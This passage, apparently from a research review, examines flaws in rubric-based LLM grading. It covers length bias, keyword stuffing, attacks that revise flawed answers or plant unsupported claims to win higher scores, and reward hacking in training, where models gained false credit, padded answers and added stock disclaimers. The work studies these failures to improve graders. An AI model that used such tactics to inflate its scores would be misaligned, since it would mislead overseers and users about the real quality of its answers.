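| 3 (essay) | 430 | 0.85 | 1,210 | 0.85 |
| Average | 200 | 0.78 | 460 | 0.78 |

On questions 1 and 2, the longer answer covers more of the required points and so scores higher. On the essay, the wordy writer uses almost three times as many characters to make the same points. That writer's answers are 2.3 times as long on average, as Sonnet's were, but the two writers' average scores are equal. Length indicates coverage within a question, though the difference in length between the writers mostly reflects style.

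In textbook examples of the paradox, the groups being compared contain different mixes of cases, as when a good hospital has a high death rate because it treats sicker patients. That can't explain this result, because every writer answered every question. At high effort, Sonnet averaged below Luna, so Sonnet must have scored lower on some questions. On those questions, either Sonnet wrote the shorter answers, as the wordy writer did on question 2, or longer answers did not score higher. A median across questions would not reveal the second possibility.

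The correlation may also be partly an artefact of the blank sheet. Lin leaves the sheet out of the agreement statistics but does not say whether the length correlation leaves it out too. If six answers of different lengths all receive full marks, adding a blank answer that scores zero produces a rank correlation of 0.61. The published data include the length of every answer, so other researchers can check this.

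### Why equal averages do not rule out a length bias

Luna and Sonnet are different models, so comparing them mixes the effect of length with every other difference between their answers:

difference in mean score = difference in quality + effect of the extra length

Sonnet's mean score is 0.007 higher than Luna's. The two could be equally good writers, marked by graders with no length bias. Sonnet's answers could also be worse by 0.05, with the graders adding 0.057 for their length. No human marked the answers, so there is no independent estimate of the difference in quality.

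The near-equality also depends on which effort levels are averaged. The published figures imply a mean score of about 0.87 for Sonnet across low and medium effort, and Lin reports that effort made little difference to Sonnet's score. The longer answers were therefore ahead by about 0.08 at low effort, but behind by 0.055 at high effort. Luna's improvement explains most of this change, which is good evidence that the graders responded to content.

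A length bias would be hard to detect in these answers because they had already earned about 0.87 of the marks on average, which left little room for false credit. If extra length led the graders to award a tenth of the missing marks, the mean score would rise by only 0.013.

Rewriting the answers at twice the length without changing their content, as in Soumik's expansion pairs, would separate the effect of length from that of quality. Lin's grades are consistent enough to make this practical. Repeated scores from the same grader on the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.05. With all 144 model-written answers, this noise would contribute a standard error of only about 0.006 to the average change in score, if the errors were independent.

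### The official answer matters most

Lin also tested which part of the marking standard the graders needed, using 12 questions whose criteria had several levels of credit. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. Each version of the test used one round of grading.

| What the grader received | Reliability | Change in mean score |
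|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer as well made the graders more lenient and less consistent. They could still distinguish the writers on a mathematics problem and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that needed the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third of its original size.

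Length bias is more likely when a grader has no official answer to check a response against, because the grader then has to decide whether the response seems right, and a long, detailed one may seem more convincing. Lin reports no length analysis for that condition. In the main study, 16 of the 24 questions had an official answer, so the similar averages for Luna and Sonnet mostly reflect grading with an official answer.

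A rubric criterion can also include the answer. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model that writes their rubrics to use criteria such as "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "Mentions the capital city of Canada". Lin's result suggests that including the answer would limit length bias, though neither study tests this.

### Small correlations elsewhere

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) compared several ways of training models with HealthBench rubrics and checked whether answer length explained the results. Correlations between length and score were no more than 0.08 in either direction. Average answer length ranged from 1,157 to 1,700 characters across methods, and adjusting for length did not change the ranking of the methods.

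This is reasonable support for their ranking but weak evidence about the grader, because each correlation is calculated across different prompts. If complicated medical cases call for longer answers and are also harder to answer well, they will lower the correlation. That could hide a grader's preference for the longer of two answers to the same question, which is Simpson's paradox again.

A correlation of 0.08 could also matter when differences between methods are small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer than average would score about 0.024 higher. On one model, Bablani and colleagues' best method beat ordinary training with rubric rewards by 0.022.

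Other benchmarks report mixed results. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which grades descriptions of images, found a correlation between verbosity and score of −0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.172 for Kimi K2.6. The paper concludes that its rubrics separate verbosity from the score, although the second correlation is clearly above zero. *NoeVera* (2026) regresses score on length, with a separate baseline for each task to avoid mixing easy and hard tasks. Adjusting for length changed its scores by less than 0.01, but the change could be this small even if the grader favoured longer answers, as long as the systems wrote answers of similar length.

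*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score for research reports by Gemini and ChatGPT, which averaged more than 6,000 words, even though the grader judged each criterion separately. Longer reports may satisfy more criteria, or a length bias may affect even narrow verdicts. According to the paper, only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant can distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity applies to training, where Mahmoud and colleagues found that length rose with success on presence-based criteria but not on absence-based ones.

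Human marks can provide a useful comparison. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had Llama 3.1 70B grade three collections of student essays that people had already marked:

| Essays | Correlation of length with human marks | Correlation of length with model marks |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (one overall mark) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (three separate marks) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
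| ELLIPSE (six separate marks) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model followed the rubric more closely than people did on ASAP 2.0. But random error could also explain why the model's marks correlated less with essay length. If the model's marks were human marks with random errors added, and the two sets correlated at 0.66, the model's correlation with length would be 0.66 times the human correlation of 0.71, or 0.47. The measured agreement between the model and people was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 at best. Random error in the model's marks can't explain the ELLIPSE result, where they correlated more with length than human marks did, because it would weaken that correlation. On those essays, the model may have given more weight than people did to length, or to something that accompanies it.

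### Natural length and padding with the same graders

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores varied with length in unpadded answers, then padded some of them. Ten AI agents wrote 989 financial research reports in Chinese, and two models graded them with yes-or-no criteria. For each increase in length of about 2.7-fold (one unit of the natural logarithm), the score rose by 9.2 points out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the grader and by 5.7 with GPT-6-luna.

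Longer reports may score higher because they cover more. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), asking Qwen3.8 Max to aim for 1,200 words cut the average length of its reports from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. The model wrote new reports for the shorter target, so the content changed along with the length.

Wang and colleagues instead took 30 existing reports and made them 40% longer, either with text from an unrelated field or by duplicating paragraphs. The logarithm of 1.4 is about 0.34, so if length itself caused the higher scores, the gain should have been about 3.1 points with DeepSeek and 1.9 with GPT-6-luna. These are the actual changes, measured against a second grading of the unchanged reports:

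| Grader | Gain predicted from length | Unrelated text (95% interval) | Duplicated paragraphs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.1 | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.9 | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

All four estimates are below the predicted gain, which is consistent with the idea that longer reports usually score higher because they contain more content. But three of the four intervals include the predicted gain, so 30 reports are too few to rule out a modest reward for length.

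The graders did respond to missing content. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered a particular question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the grader. The grading procedure may also have reduced the effect of padding. The grader first selects the passages relevant to each question and then applies the criteria to those passages, so it may never score the unrelated text.

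That filter would be less useful against on-topic elaboration that adds nothing, the kind GPT-4o-mini preferred in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

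## Answers that repeat the wording of the criteria

Text borrowed from the rubric is always on topic, so a filter that discards irrelevant passages will usually keep it. This makes keyword stuffing a harder test for a grader than irrelevant sentences or a second copy of the answer. There is also less evidence on it, because most researchers who attacked rubrics changed the answers' claims, tone or structure along with the wording.

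Checklists encourage keyword matching because each criterion names what the grader should look for, often in the words a good answer would use. The grader also judges each criterion separately. A teacher marking a whole essay would notice a string of technical terms at the end and think less of the writer. But a grader that only has to decide whether the answer mentions carbon dioxide can give credit for the term wherever it appears, so one sentence full of terms from the criteria could earn credit on several of them.

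A narrow question may also make a grader more likely to find what it is looking for. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models look for faults in role-play dialogues. When the models checked for every kind of fault at once, they reported at most about 15 faults, even in dialogues with 20. When they checked for one kind at a time, they no longer hit that limit, but they reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

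### Four answers to one criterion

Many criteria have the form "mentions ways to do X, such as A, B and C". Suppose the rubric for "How should I store home-baked bread?" includes the criterion "Mentions ways to slow mould on bread, such as freezing it, cooling it before wrapping and keeping it in a dry box."

An experimenter takes an answer that doesn't discuss mould and adds one of the four sentences below. The table gives the right verdict for this criterion and for a stricter version that also requires the answer to explain why at least one method works. The last column shows how many of the criterion's ten content words (ways, slow, mould, bread, freezing, cooling, wrapping, keeping, dry, box) the sentence contains, counting "freeze" as "freezing".

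| Added sentence | Criterion as written | With a reason required | Words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread mould: freezing, cooling, wrapping, dry box. | Not met | Not met | 7 |
| Ways to slow mould on bread include freezing it, cooling it before wrapping and keeping it in a dry box. | Met | Not met | 10 |
| Ways to slow mould on bread are outside the scope of this answer. | Not met | Not met | 4 |
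| Freeze the loaf to prevent mould. | Met | Not met | 2 |

The bare list fails because it doesn't recommend anything. It includes wrapping a loaf while it is still warm, which encourages mould, so a reader could not tell what to do and what to avoid. If the user had asked for a list of ways to slow mould, however, "freezing, a dry box" would be a curt but correct answer.

The restated criterion deserves credit even though nearly every word is copied, because this criterion contains the information it requires. A grader that rejected the sentence would be requiring originality, which the rubric doesn't. An answer that copied only the first half, "There are several good ways to slow mould on bread", should fail because it doesn't name any of them. "This answer explains how to slow mould" should also fail, because it describes the answer without supplying the content.

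The third sentence mentions the topic but declines to discuss it, so a grader that accepts it is probably checking only whether the topic appears. The sentence would be harder to grade if it included an example. "I won't go into ways to slow mould, such as freezing the loaf" tells the reader one method, so it arguably meets a criterion that requires only a mention.

The fourth sentence gives good advice without explaining it, so it meets the criterion as written but not the stricter version. A grader that accepts it under both is probably applying only part of the stricter criterion.

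A program that counted matching words could not get all four verdicts right. It would have to accept two matches to credit the plain advice, and it would then also accept the bare list and the refusal. A language model can do better, but you have to test whether it does. The test also needs a control that meets both versions, such as "Freeze the loaf, because mould can't grow at that temperature."

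### When one example is enough

Grading instructions often say that an answer need not include every example in a criterion. HealthBench's instructions tell the grader to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfies all of it, but make an exception for examples introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". This exception is sensible because, without it, a model in training would learn to list every example it could think of. If a criterion asked for a way to store bread, such as freezing the loaf or keeping it in a dry box, an answer that recommended only freezing would fail.

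Under the exception, one example is enough, but the answer must still meet the rest of the criterion. If the criterion says only "mentions", the grader is right to accept a bare mention, and any fault lies in the rubric. If the criterion also requires a recommendation or a reason, a grader may wrongly apply the exception to that part too. It then gives false credit by marking the whole criterion as met because the answer mentions "freezing".

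Longer lists of examples also create more chances for an accidental match. Suppose an answer that doesn't address the criterion has a 10% chance of containing any given example for some unrelated reason. If these chances are independent and the grader accepts any one example, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^k

for k examples. That is 27% with three examples and 47% with six. If the grader required all three, the chance would be only 0.1%, but many good answers would fail.

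A rubric writer can fix most of this problem without losing flexibility by changing the verb. The criterion "Recommends at least one way to slow mould on bread and explains why it works" still allows any sensible method, and a grader that follows it will reject all four sentences in the table.

### Flawed answers revised to fit a rubric

Li and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of whether a rubric can be used to mislead the judge that applies it. They took 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, including coding and open questions, with one answer in each pair known to be better. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rubrics. GPT-4o-mini then revised the worse answer in each pair to look better under every heading of the rubric while keeping its flaws. Its edits were small, such as adding obvious facts, hedges or generic remarks, or using more formal vocabulary.

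Six judges scored every answer separately. A judge was correct about a pair if it scored the better answer more than half a point higher. The table shows each judge's percentage accuracy with the rubric and how many percentage points that accuracy fell when the revised answers replaced the originals. The falls were calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Original answers | Revised answers | Fall with rubric | Fall without rubric |
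|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.9 | 64.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 63.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.3 | 66.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 74.2 | 71.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The last column matters most for keyword stuffing. A judge that isn't given the rubric can't match an answer against its wording, so a fall without the rubric must have another cause, such as a general bias toward polished or longer answers. Only the extra fall with the rubric could come from matching. It ranges from 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 3.8 for QwQ-32B, and averages about 2.

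An average of 2 points is small, and some of the individual differences may be noise. If a revision changed the judge's verdict on 10% of pairs, the standard error of one fall would be about 1 point, and that of a difference between two falls would probably be larger. Li and colleagues also sampled most heavily from the kinds of task where a pilot had found the largest changes, so the average over ordinary tasks is probably lower.

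The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of copied wording, because GPT-4o-mini could make an answer look more complete or more careful without using any phrase from the rubric. The accuracy figures are also valid only if the revised answer remained the worse of the two, and an added fact could occasionally have made it the better one.

In a second version of the attack, which came closer to copying, GPT-4o-mini replaced a few of the weak answer's terms with equivalents from a reference answer and imitated the reference's structure. The judges' accuracy then fell by 9.3 to 15.9 points when they also had the reference, and by 6.2 to 10.8 points when they did not. The gap, 3.1 to 6.4 points depending on the judge, is the paper's best evidence that judges give credit for resembling the text they are given. But the revisions borrowed structure as well as terms, and the large fall without the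 reference suggests that they also made the answers more convincing in general, or even improved some of them.

In a different experiment, Li and colleagues revised creative stories to exploit faults that no rubric criterion covered, then measured the gains in score. Depending on the judge, 15–29% of the revised stories gained at least half a point, compared with 4–19% in the baseline without an attack. The increase was between 8 and 12 percentage points for each of the five judges. This is evidence that judges overlook faults the rubric leaves out, but the attack did not depend on repeating the criteria.

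### Criteria that reward an unsupported claim

A grader can also apply a rubric perfectly and still prefer the worse answer if a criterion requires the wrong content. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents. Each question presses for a definite conclusion, and an honest answer has to explain why the documents don't support one.

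One question calls for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric criterion that gave full credit for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

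The full test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without being told that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that an honest answer must make and those it must avoid.

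The attack succeeds if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 questions. The success rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

Qin and colleagues also examined 45 hard questions, chosen because attacks had succeeded against at least two of three models' rubrics. Success rates on these questions were 36–98%. When they turned the certificates into rubrics, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these questions, but the result was partly guaranteed because the final check used the same certificates. With only 45 questions, the true success rate could also be as high as about 8%.

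The rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics by Opus 5, attacks by GPT-5.5 and the grader's scores fixed, and changed only the checker:

| Checker | Successful attacks out of 45 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 75.6% |

The other two checkers flagged all 15 of the answers that Opus flagged, so they disagree with Opus only about answers it did not flag. One of the benchmark's authors, labeling 40 other answers without seeing Opus's labels, agreed with it on 38. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to settle which checker is right. If the two stricter checkers are right about the disputed answers, the published range of 8–26% is probably too low.

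The checker matters so much because the rubrics offered little protection against prohibited claims. In 2,100 recorded tests, 522 attack answers violated the certificate, and only 8 of these scored below the honest answer. The success rate therefore mostly measures how often the attacker chose to make an unsupported claim.

These attacks change factual claims, so they are weak evidence about keyword matching. In the ivermectin example, the criterion required "0.0%" and the answer supplied it, so the grader didn't mistake a borrowed phrase for content. Even a better grader would have given the same score, because the fault was in the rubric.

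The attacks also required a model trying to exploit the rubric. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet answered 18 of the hard questions five times each without seeing the rubric, and the answer the grader scored highest was selected. For 13 questions, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the selected answer was honest for all 13. The sample is too small to show that such rubrics are safe, but the result suggests that the 36–98% rates describe deliberate attacks better than ordinary use.

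### Answers written to exploit one criterion

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics meant to be reused across many prompts, and made their own by extracting criteria from pairs of answers that people had compared. For each criterion, they had a model write 500 answers intended to score highly while defeating that criterion's purpose. The model's instructions named strategies such as inventing authorities, using needlessly complex language and hiding thin content behind elaborate formatting.

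DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers out of 10. Mistral Large 3 then judged whether each answer that scored at least 7 had earned its score or exploited the criterion. By this measure, 46.4% of attacks on the original PReMISE criteria succeeded.

One criterion required the response to derive its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker could add citations and mechanistic terms without basing any claim on actual evidence or a real mechanism. This resembles keyword stuffing because the answer has the surface features a grader would expect from the criterion. But invented sources are also false claims, and none of the attack strategies added only the criterion's own terms.

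Roy and colleagues then rewrote the criteria. Some revisions specified what should not earn credit, such as "listing terminology without applying it", while others capped the score of an answer with a serious fault. In the bread example, a grader following the first kind of revision would reject the bare list.

The rewritten criteria reduced successful attacks to 36.0%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly, fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. A more aggressive set of revisions reduced successful attacks to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488. The judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at about 65% under both sets, so the revisions don't seem to have made them worse at telling ordinary answers apart. This check matters because harsher criteria could also reduce successful attacks by lowering every score, even for good answers.

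The absolute rates are less certain than the improvement. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, 22 of which Mistral had flagged as exploits. A majority agreed with 16 of those flags and found 3 exploits that Mistral had missed. Mistral was instructed to treat excessive formality and elaborate formatting as warning signs, so it may have flagged some answers for their style even though their content deserved the score.

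Roy et al. and Qin et al. both suggest that specific criteria are easier to exploit because they give an attacker a clear target, but Roy et al.'s results are mixed. Attacks succeeded most often, 51.7% of the time, against Inverse CAI, which produces a few broad principles such as preferring the response that "provides clear context". AgentEval's criteria are also general, but only 33.0% of attacks on them succeeded. The lowest rate, 29.7%, was for criteria so narrow that they applied to about 3% of prompts in one dataset.

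On the hard questions in *ImpossibleRubrics*, a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers had a success rate of 64%. Four of the eleven models wrote specific rubrics that did better than the generic one, and the other seven did not. What a criterion requires and explicitly excludes may therefore matter more than how specific it is. Requiring a reason makes the bread criterion harder to exploit, although it also makes it more specific.

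### Predicting verdicts from the criteria alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests how well a grader's verdicts can be predicted from the criteria alone, without the question or answer. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, grade answers from several other models against the criteria of HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria. It did better than chance on both benchmarks, and on some measures it scored above 0.8, even after adjustments for the imbalance between met and unmet criteria.

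The paper argues that the correct verdict should not be predictable from the rubric alone. But some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most medical answers recommend seeing a doctor, for example, and few give the right starting dose of a second-line drug. Suppose answers meet half of the criteria 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A classifier that learned to tell the two groups of criteria apart would predict a flawless grader's verdicts with 80% accuracy. The ability to predict verdicts from the rubric alone is therefore not evidence of a grading error.

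The researchers recognised that differences in difficulty could explain the result, so they also changed the answers while keeping the criteria fixed. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The grader's verdicts differed as they should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. This is stronger evidence of a fault, though some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

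Topic matching could explain part of this failure. Two answers written for the same criterion probably share much of its vocabulary, even if one contradicts it, so a grader that looks for the topic would accept both. But the remaining 62.3% of pairs would also count any in which the grader rejected both answers, and rejecting a good answer isn't false credit. The grader is small and old, so a current model could do much better.

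The paper reports that the signal in the criteria that predicts a verdict is spread across their meaning and cannot be reduced to keywords. None of the experiments tested answers that copied words from the criteria, so this finding doesn't show that graders ignore copied words. A grader could be vulnerable to keyword stuffing even if no single word in the criteria predicted its verdicts.

### Testing wording alone

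Walsh and Ivan's test comes closest to isolating borrowed wording, but the sentence they used named only the general skill being tested. The attacks by Li, Qin, Roy and their colleagues used more of the rubric, but also added claims to the answers or changed their style or structure. None of these results shows how often copied terms alone earn false credit.

A cleaner experiment would start with criteria that an answer fails. One version of the answer would gain a list of terms from the failed criterion, and the other a list of the same length from an unrelated criterion. The effect of matching would be

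keyword effect = P(met | terms from this criterion) − P(met | terms from another criterion)

Both versions end with an odd list of words, so the effects of extra length and strange formatting should largely cancel. If the grader gave false credit 10% of the time with matching terms and 2% with unrelated ones, the keyword effect would be 8 percentage points. With 500 failed criteria and independent verdicts, its standard error would be about 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily detect it.

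A criterion that includes the answer, such as the one naming Ottawa as Canada's capital, is unsuitable for this test because anyone who copies the whole criterion has answered it correctly. Such criteria help the grader, but they also reveal the answer to any writer who can see the rubric, and a grader that follows the rubric will have to give credit for the copied text.

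## What models learn when a rubric grader is the training reward

In the experiments described so far, a person or a prompted model decided what to add to an answer. A model in training tries far more variations, so it can find faults in a grader that no experimenter thought to test. Several groups have trained models against rubric graders and used stronger models to check the results. Weak graders gave increasing false credit during training, and answers grew much longer even when the grader was fairly accurate.

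### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the strong one. The trained model never saw the rubrics, so it could learn what tends to earn credit but could not copy the criteria.

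A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the training grader. Every 25 training steps, both applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each field, so any gap between their scores came from different verdicts on the same answers.

The main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the false share of the credit that the model has just gained. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Then

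exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

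A rising exploitation rate does not prove that a model is learning to exploit its grader. Suppose an answer set leaves 700 equally weighted criteria unmet, and the grader gives each one a random 10% chance of false credit at every checkpoint. About 63 of them would newly receive false credit each time (700 × 0.1 × 0.9, since a criterion must have gone uncredited at the previous checkpoint). If the model earned 98 correct new credits early in training but only 34 later, the rate would rise from 39% to 65% with no change in the number of false credits. Under GPT-4o-mini, however, total false credit must have grown, because the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

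The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Since the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of the 15–28% may be the panel's error.

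HealthBench provided an outside check on the two medical runs, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, but still finished well above where it started. This suggests that a lenient grader wastes much of the training without undoing it. However, HealthBench's rubrics also consist mostly of presence-based criteria, so the benchmark could miss damage that such criteria don't measure.

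### What the graders wrongly accepted

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and no member of the panel did. For each case, GPT-5.4 described in one sentence what the grader had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six types. The examples below are made up.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
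| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 32.9% | States that yeast makes the gas and gluten traps it | Only the yeast |
| Accepts an incomplete list | 3.1% | Names three ways to slow mould | Two ways |
| Infers a claim nobody stated | 17.9% | States that the gas is carbon dioxide | "Yeast produces gas" |
| Overlooks a missing reason or qualifier | 16.6% | Recommends freezing the loaf and explains why | Only the recommendation |
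| Accepts a related concept | 8.3% | States that gluten traps the gas | Says that starch does |
| Matches on topic alone | 21.1% | Explains how gluten affects rising | "Gluten plays an important part" |

Keyword stuffing would exploit topic matching. The static tests in the previous section hardly isolated this fault, but here it accounts for about a fifth of the false credit, on answers that nobody wrote as a test. This is good evidence that graders make the mistake, but weaker evidence that models learn to cause it, because the mix of errors barely changed during training. If the model were learning to name topics without explaining them, topic matching's share of the errors would probably have grown.

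The mix of types was also nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than weaknesses specific to one model. That is plausible, but the boundaries between types are loose. For example, a criterion that requires a recommendation and a reason could fall under the first row or the fourth. A language model also did all the sorting.

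Rubric writers can act on the first two rows, which cover 36% of the errors, by splitting any criterion that combines two requirements. With a combined criterion, the grader has to decide how much credit to give a response that meets only one requirement. Separate criteria remove that decision.

### A better grader can still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the medical model trained by the strong grader to test how much an incomplete rubric matters when the grading is accurate. The panel of three models compared the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it then judged without the rubric.

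The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. When a language model classified 12,956 criteria, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. For HealthBench, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

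Training raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each type's gain by its weight shows where the higher score came from:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
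| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

Nearly half of the 13.5-point gain came from specific statements, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy, which a model can't easily replace with filler. But safety disclaimers accounted for more than a fifth of the gain with only 8.4% of the weight, and one stock sentence about consulting a doctor can get that credit on many prompts. A similar stock sentence about respect raised scores in Walsh and Ivan's test, but here the model learned the sentence in training without help.

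### Longer answers, and what the extra text contains

The trained model's answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. To see which criteria were associated with this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues took the answers to each of 500 prompts at eight checkpoints and compared each answer's length and score with that prompt's average. This keeps differences in difficulty between prompts from hiding the relationship, as they can when all the answers are pooled. Longer answers tended to do better on presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had almost no correlation with success on absence-based criteria (−0.005).

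These figures are weak evidence that presence-based criteria make answers longer. Length and presence-based success both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over the same eight checkpoints will correlate. Absence-based success stayed flat, so it could hardly correlate with anything that rose. Comparing several answers to the same prompt at the same checkpoint would remove the shared trend. A better test would be to train two models on the same prompts, give one more weight on absence-based criteria, and see whether its answers stay shorter. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established causation, and name experiments of this kind as the next step. They also trained only one model per setting.

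Some of the extra text is useful. Judges without the rubric also found the answers more complete, and most of the new credit was for content that the rubric asked for. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining extra text contributes nothing. One way to measure this would be to delete sentences one at a time and count those whose removal changes neither a verdict nor an expert's view of the answer.

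The ratings for factual correctness also do not clearly show how accurate the answers are, because the scale counts errors and longer answers have more room for them. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more false claims (0.204), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.008). The scale gives 5 to an answer with one or two minor errors and 3 to an answer with three or four. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one error and an answer with 60 has three, so tripling the length can lower the rating by two points even though the error rate is the same. A patient who acts on every statement would still be worse off with the longer answer.

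The instructions for judging without a rubric also favour short answers. Conciseness is one of the five rated qualities, and the judges must score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable view of quality, but it partly determines the judges' preference for the original model. No person compared the two models' answers, so it is unknown how many patients or doctors would share that preference.

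Excluding ties, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer 57% of the time on HealthBench prompts and 82% on the other medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics can't explain the weaker preference, because the model never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, from 2,067 characters to 3,444.

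### A bonus for particular words

In ordinary training, researchers have to infer what the grader rewards. CHERRL, an experimental setup for studying flawed graders, plants a known fault instead. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the reward

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

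One copy of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded each answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second copy checked for one chosen feature and set the bonus to 1 if the answer had it. Because the rubric score and the bonus were separate, the researchers could see whether answers were improving or only gaining the rewarded feature.

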